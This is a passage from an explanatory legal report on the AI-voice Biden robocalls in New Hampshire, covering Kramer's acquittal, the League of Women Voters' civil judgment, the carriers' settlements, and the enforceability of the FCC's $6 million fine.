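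In its April 2025 letter, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force counted at least 630 traceback notices to Lingo since 2019. That total is hard to reconcile with the League of Women Voters' two earlier counts, which add up to 690, though some notices may appear in both of the League's counts.

The task force's figures can't show whether the settlement reduced the number of suspicious calls on Lingo's network. The roughly 105 notices since November 2023 average about six a month, but the count starts nine months before the consent decree and presumably includes traces of the Biden calls. Lingo also had until 19 November 2024 to put its new procedures into practice, so they applied for only about the last five months of the period.

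## The New Hampshire prosecution, the voters' lawsuit and the unpaid fine

A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge on 13 June 2025, although he had admitted ordering the calls. That November, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters who had received the calls. Kramer has said he will pay neither that sum nor the FCC's $6 million fine.

### The indictments

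On 23 May 2024, the day the FCC proposed its fine, Formella announced 26 state charges against Kramer. County grand juries returned the indictments, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported, though some accounts wrongly attribute them to a federal grand jury.

Steven Kramer faced one felony and one misdemeanour count for each of 13 residents who had received the call. Five lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

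The felony was voter suppression, defined as knowingly trying to prevent or deter someone from voting based on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds ...". Because an attempt is enough, the state did not have to show that anyone had stayed at home. The misdemeanour was placing a phone call and falsely claiming during it to be a candidate for office. Kramer had not dialled the numbers or spoken the words himself, so the state charged him with responsibility for other people's conduct as well as his own.

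The county cases ended in a single trial in Belknap County Superior Court, with 11 counts of each offence instead of 13, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). News reports of the trial do not explain the reduction. It matches the number of Merrimack County voters in the county cases, which was two, but that may be a coincidence. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to one year in jail, for a maximum of 88 years.

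### The trial

The trial opened in Laconia on 5 June 2025, and the argument was partly about whether New Hampshire had held a real primary. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had moved the state out of its traditional early place in the nominating calendar. New Hampshire voted on 23 January 2024 anyway, and Biden won on write-in votes. The DNC had threatened not to seat the state's delegates at the national convention but later dropped the threat.

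Prosecutors wanted to keep this dispute from the jury because they thought it was irrelevant and confusing. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March, according to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). She reasoned that the DNC's actions, and Kramer's understanding of them, were relevant to his motive and intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held its presidential primary, as the law defines it, on 23 January 2024, but they were free to reject that conclusion.

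Kramer's lawyer, Thomas Reid, relied on the ruling. In his opening statement, he described the message as Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on the DNC, News-Press NOW reported. Litterst reported in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* that the defence also called New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, and questioned him about the primary.

Kramer testified the next day. He said he often got calls from people using AI in campaigns, worried about the lack of regulation, and had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking. He told the jury he had no regrets. He also said he had not been trying to influence an election, because he didn't consider the primary a real one, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*.

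Kramer's conduct in January 2024 fits this account only in part. A warning works only if people eventually learn who gave it and why, and Kramer planned to speak up after South Carolina's primary. But Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails, which is odd if Kramer intended to reveal everything a month later. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination and stood to gain if Biden's supporters stayed at home. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement and distanced itself from Kramer.

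Ramer summarised the defence's legal arguments in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. On the felony charges, the defence argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. On the misdemeanour charges, it argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

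### Why the jury could acquit him

Kramer's admission established that he was behind the calls. The jury also had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that he had knowingly tried to deter people from voting and that the message had presented the speaker as a candidate, and phone records couldn't prove either point.

Ramer wrote that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but quoted none of them, and jurors do not have to give reasons for a not-guilty verdict. Some may have believed that Kramer wanted publicity and did not care whether anyone stayed at home. Others may have accepted that a vote the national party had disowned was not an election. Jurors may also have thought that decades in prison was too harsh a punishment for a stunt, although nothing in the reporting shows this.

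The straw-poll argument looks legally weak. New Hampshire ran the primary, and a person who stayed away because of the call lost a vote in it, whatever the DNC intended to do with the result. The argument was more useful as evidence of Kramer's state of mind, which is why Leonard let the jury hear it. The impersonation argument is stronger, because the law refers to a "candidate for office" and Biden was running for re-election but was not on the New Hampshire ballot. A jury could reasonably doubt that the words covered him.

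The verdict did not decide these questions for future cases. Another prosecutor could bring the same charges over a similar call, and a jury could convict.

### The voters' lawsuit

The civil case, *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, began in federal court on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the indictments became public. The plaintiffs were the national League, its New Hampshire branch and three voters, Nancy Marashio, James Fieseher and Patricia Gingrich, who received the call on their home landlines. They sued Kramer, Lingo and Life, and added Voice Broadcasting in May.

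They made four claims:

- **Voting Rights Act, section 11(b):** the call was an attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters.
- **TCPA:** it used an artificial or prerecorded voice without the voters' consent.
- **New Hampshire's law on prerecorded political messages:** it did not say within the first 30 seconds who was behind it and who had paid.
- **New Hampshire's law on the origin of campaign calls:** it misrepresented where it came from, including by showing a false number.

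Life and Voice Broadcasting asked Judge Steven McAuliffe to dismiss the case. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway, and the companies argued that it was at most misinformation, which the Voting Rights Act does not prohibit. McAuliffe rejected this argument in an order of 26 March 2025. He held that a threat need not be violent, and found that the call made one by suggesting that voting in the primary could cancel or dilute a person's vote in November. The Act also covers attempts, so it did not matter that the call had failed to deter the plaintiffs.

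This is a broad reading of "threat". McAuliffe relied heavily on rulings about Jacob Wohl's robocalls, which warned of legal, economic and even physical consequences for people who voted by mail. Kramer's message misinformed voters about how voting works but did not say that anyone would do anything to them. If misinformation alone is enough, section 11(b) may cover many lies about elections that people would not ordinarily call intimidation.

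The companies said they had not "initiated" the calls, the word the TCPA uses for calls to home lines. McAuliffe turned to FCC rulings from 2013 and 2015, under which a company initiates a call if it takes the steps needed to physically place it, or if it is so involved that the law should treat it as having done so. Knowingly letting a client use a calling platform for unlawful purposes can count towards that involvement. McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that neither company had initiated the calls, and held that they might still be liable depending on what they knew and did.

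The companies also claimed not to have known the call's content or purpose. McAuliffe thought Voice Broadcasting had undermined this claim by proposing the closing sentence about getting off the list. He also rejected the argument that the sentence satisfied the TCPA's opt-out rules, because those rules require an automatic system but the message gave people the treasurer's private number.

The ruling did not find that the companies had broken the law, because at that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The next day, McAuliffe refused to impose a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without one and their request was too vague.

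### The companies' settlements

Lingo had told the court that it was a victim of the scheme, not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*. It left the case on 26 March 2025, the day McAuliffe ruled against the other two companies. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the claims against Lingo permanently, without costs or fees.

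Life and Voice Broadcasting settled two months later. In the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), which McAuliffe signed on 23 May, they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of the Voting Rights Act. They paid no damages under the judgment, and each side covered its own legal costs.

The companies agreed to collect a signed statement from the client for every caller ID number and to build software that checks each campaign against those statements. An employee must also listen to the recording before the calls go out. If the review finds a spoofed number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the client's contract without a refund, refuse to work with that client again and alert the authorities. A breach would put them in contempt of court.

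A statement for each number improves on the blanket form that Life had given Lingo, but it still relies on the client's word, and Kramer could have signed one for the treasurer's number. Having an employee listen to the recording is the better safeguard, because the Biden message would have been hard to mistake for an ordinary campaign call.

### The weight of the FCC's rulings in court

McAuliffe's use of the FCC's definitions was routine in March 2025. Challenges to FCC orders go to the federal appeals courts, so many trial judges had concluded they could not question the agency's reading of the TCPA in an ordinary lawsuit.

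The Supreme Court ended that practice on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over unsolicited fax advertisements. The FCC had ruled that the TCPA's limits on such faxes did not cover those received through online services, and the lower courts had treated the ruling as binding. The justices held, six to three, that a trial court must interpret the statute for itself and should give the FCC's view appropriate respect but can disagree with it.

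The FCC's ruling that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices is therefore open to challenge in any private lawsuit. A challenge would not help someone who sends recordings, as Kramer did, but a company whose AI holds live conversations could argue that its system is not an "artificial voice" as Congress meant the term in 1991. The ordinary meaning of "artificial voice" supports the FCC. Its definition of "initiate" is probably easier to challenge, because the FCC based much of it on the law's purposes.

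According to the National Law Review, judges have been divided since *McLaughlin* over whether the TCPA's do-not-call rules cover text messages. Most still treat a text as a call, as the FCC does, although they are free to disagree with the agency.

### The judgment against Kramer

Kramer never answered the lawsuit. The court entered a default against him on 29 August 2024 and therefore treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as admitted. He also missed a hearing in September 2025. In October, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended judgment against him on all four claims (*Report and Recommendation*, 2025). Nobody objected, and McAuliffe approved the recommendation on 20 November.

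The TCPA allows $500 per violation and each of the two state laws allows $1,000. A court can triple these sums if the violation was knowing or wilful, and Saint-Marc did so, citing the FCC's findings against Kramer as persuasive evidence. Each voter's award was therefore:

($500 + $1,000 + $1,000) × 3 = $7,500.

She explained in a footnote that the acquittal didn't bar the lawsuit, because the voters had sued under different laws and had to show only that their claims were more likely true than not.

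The League had asked for an order telling Kramer to obey the laws he had broken. Saint-Marc thought this too broad and listed specific conduct instead. Anywhere in the United States, Kramer is permanently banned from:

- running a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that intimidates voters or tries to;
- using an automatic dialling system for election calls that convincingly fake someone's words without that person's consent;
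- knowingly causing false caller ID to appear on election calls;
- sending prerecorded political messages that do not say within 30 seconds whom they are for and who paid;
- knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call.

The second ban may be narrower than it looks because it uses the TCPA's definition of an automatic dialling system, which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Kramer supplied a list of voters to call, so this ban might not cover a repeat of the New Hampshire calls, but the other bans would.

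Kramer contested nothing, so the League of Women Voters overstated the outcome when it called it a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. Courts disagree about whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b). The Justice Department had filed a statement in July 2024 supporting their right to sue, but Saint-Marc assumed they had that right without deciding the question. McAuliffe's order of March 2025 is more useful to future plaintiffs because he wrote it after hearing arguments from both sides, though it does not bind other judges.

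Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he wrote in an email quoted in its article *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. But he had been in default for more than nine months when the jury acquitted him, so the dates don't support his explanation. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would consider further action if he didn't pay.

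### The unpaid fine

As of late November 2025, Kramer had also refused to pay the $6 million fine. The FCC cannot collect an unpaid fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue. The department does not appear to have sued Kramer, but it has sued in at least one other robocall case, against a white supremacist in Montana who had not paid a $9.9 million fine for thousands of racist calls, according to Law360's *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller*.

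For a time it was unclear whether FCC fines were constitutional. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings. AT&T and Verizon made the same argument against more than $100 million in FCC fines over access to their customers' location data. One federal appeals court threw out a fine and another sided with the FCC (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process*, 2026).

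On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the agency can issue forfeiture orders without a jury because they do not finally settle what anyone owes. A duty to pay arises only after the government wins a new jury trial, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the decision punished the two carriers for obeying orders they believed were binding. Both had paid, and the Court did not decide whether they should get refunds.

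Kramer is better off than the carriers in this respect because he paid nothing. His fine is still valid as a statement of what the FCC thinks he owes, but he has no enforceable duty to pay until a court orders it. If the Justice Department sued, he could ask a jury to decide afresh whether he had meant to defraud or harm anyone, and repeat the explanation he gave in Laconia.

That defence would probably be less effective the second time, because the government would need to show only that its case was more likely true than not, and the Truth in Caller ID Act does not require an election or a candidate. Even if the primary was a straw poll, Kramer put the treasurer's number on thousands of calls, expecting people to ring it. He would also have to appear in court to make the defence. If he ignored the government's suit as he ignored the voters', a judge could enter a default judgment against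 him without a jury trial.
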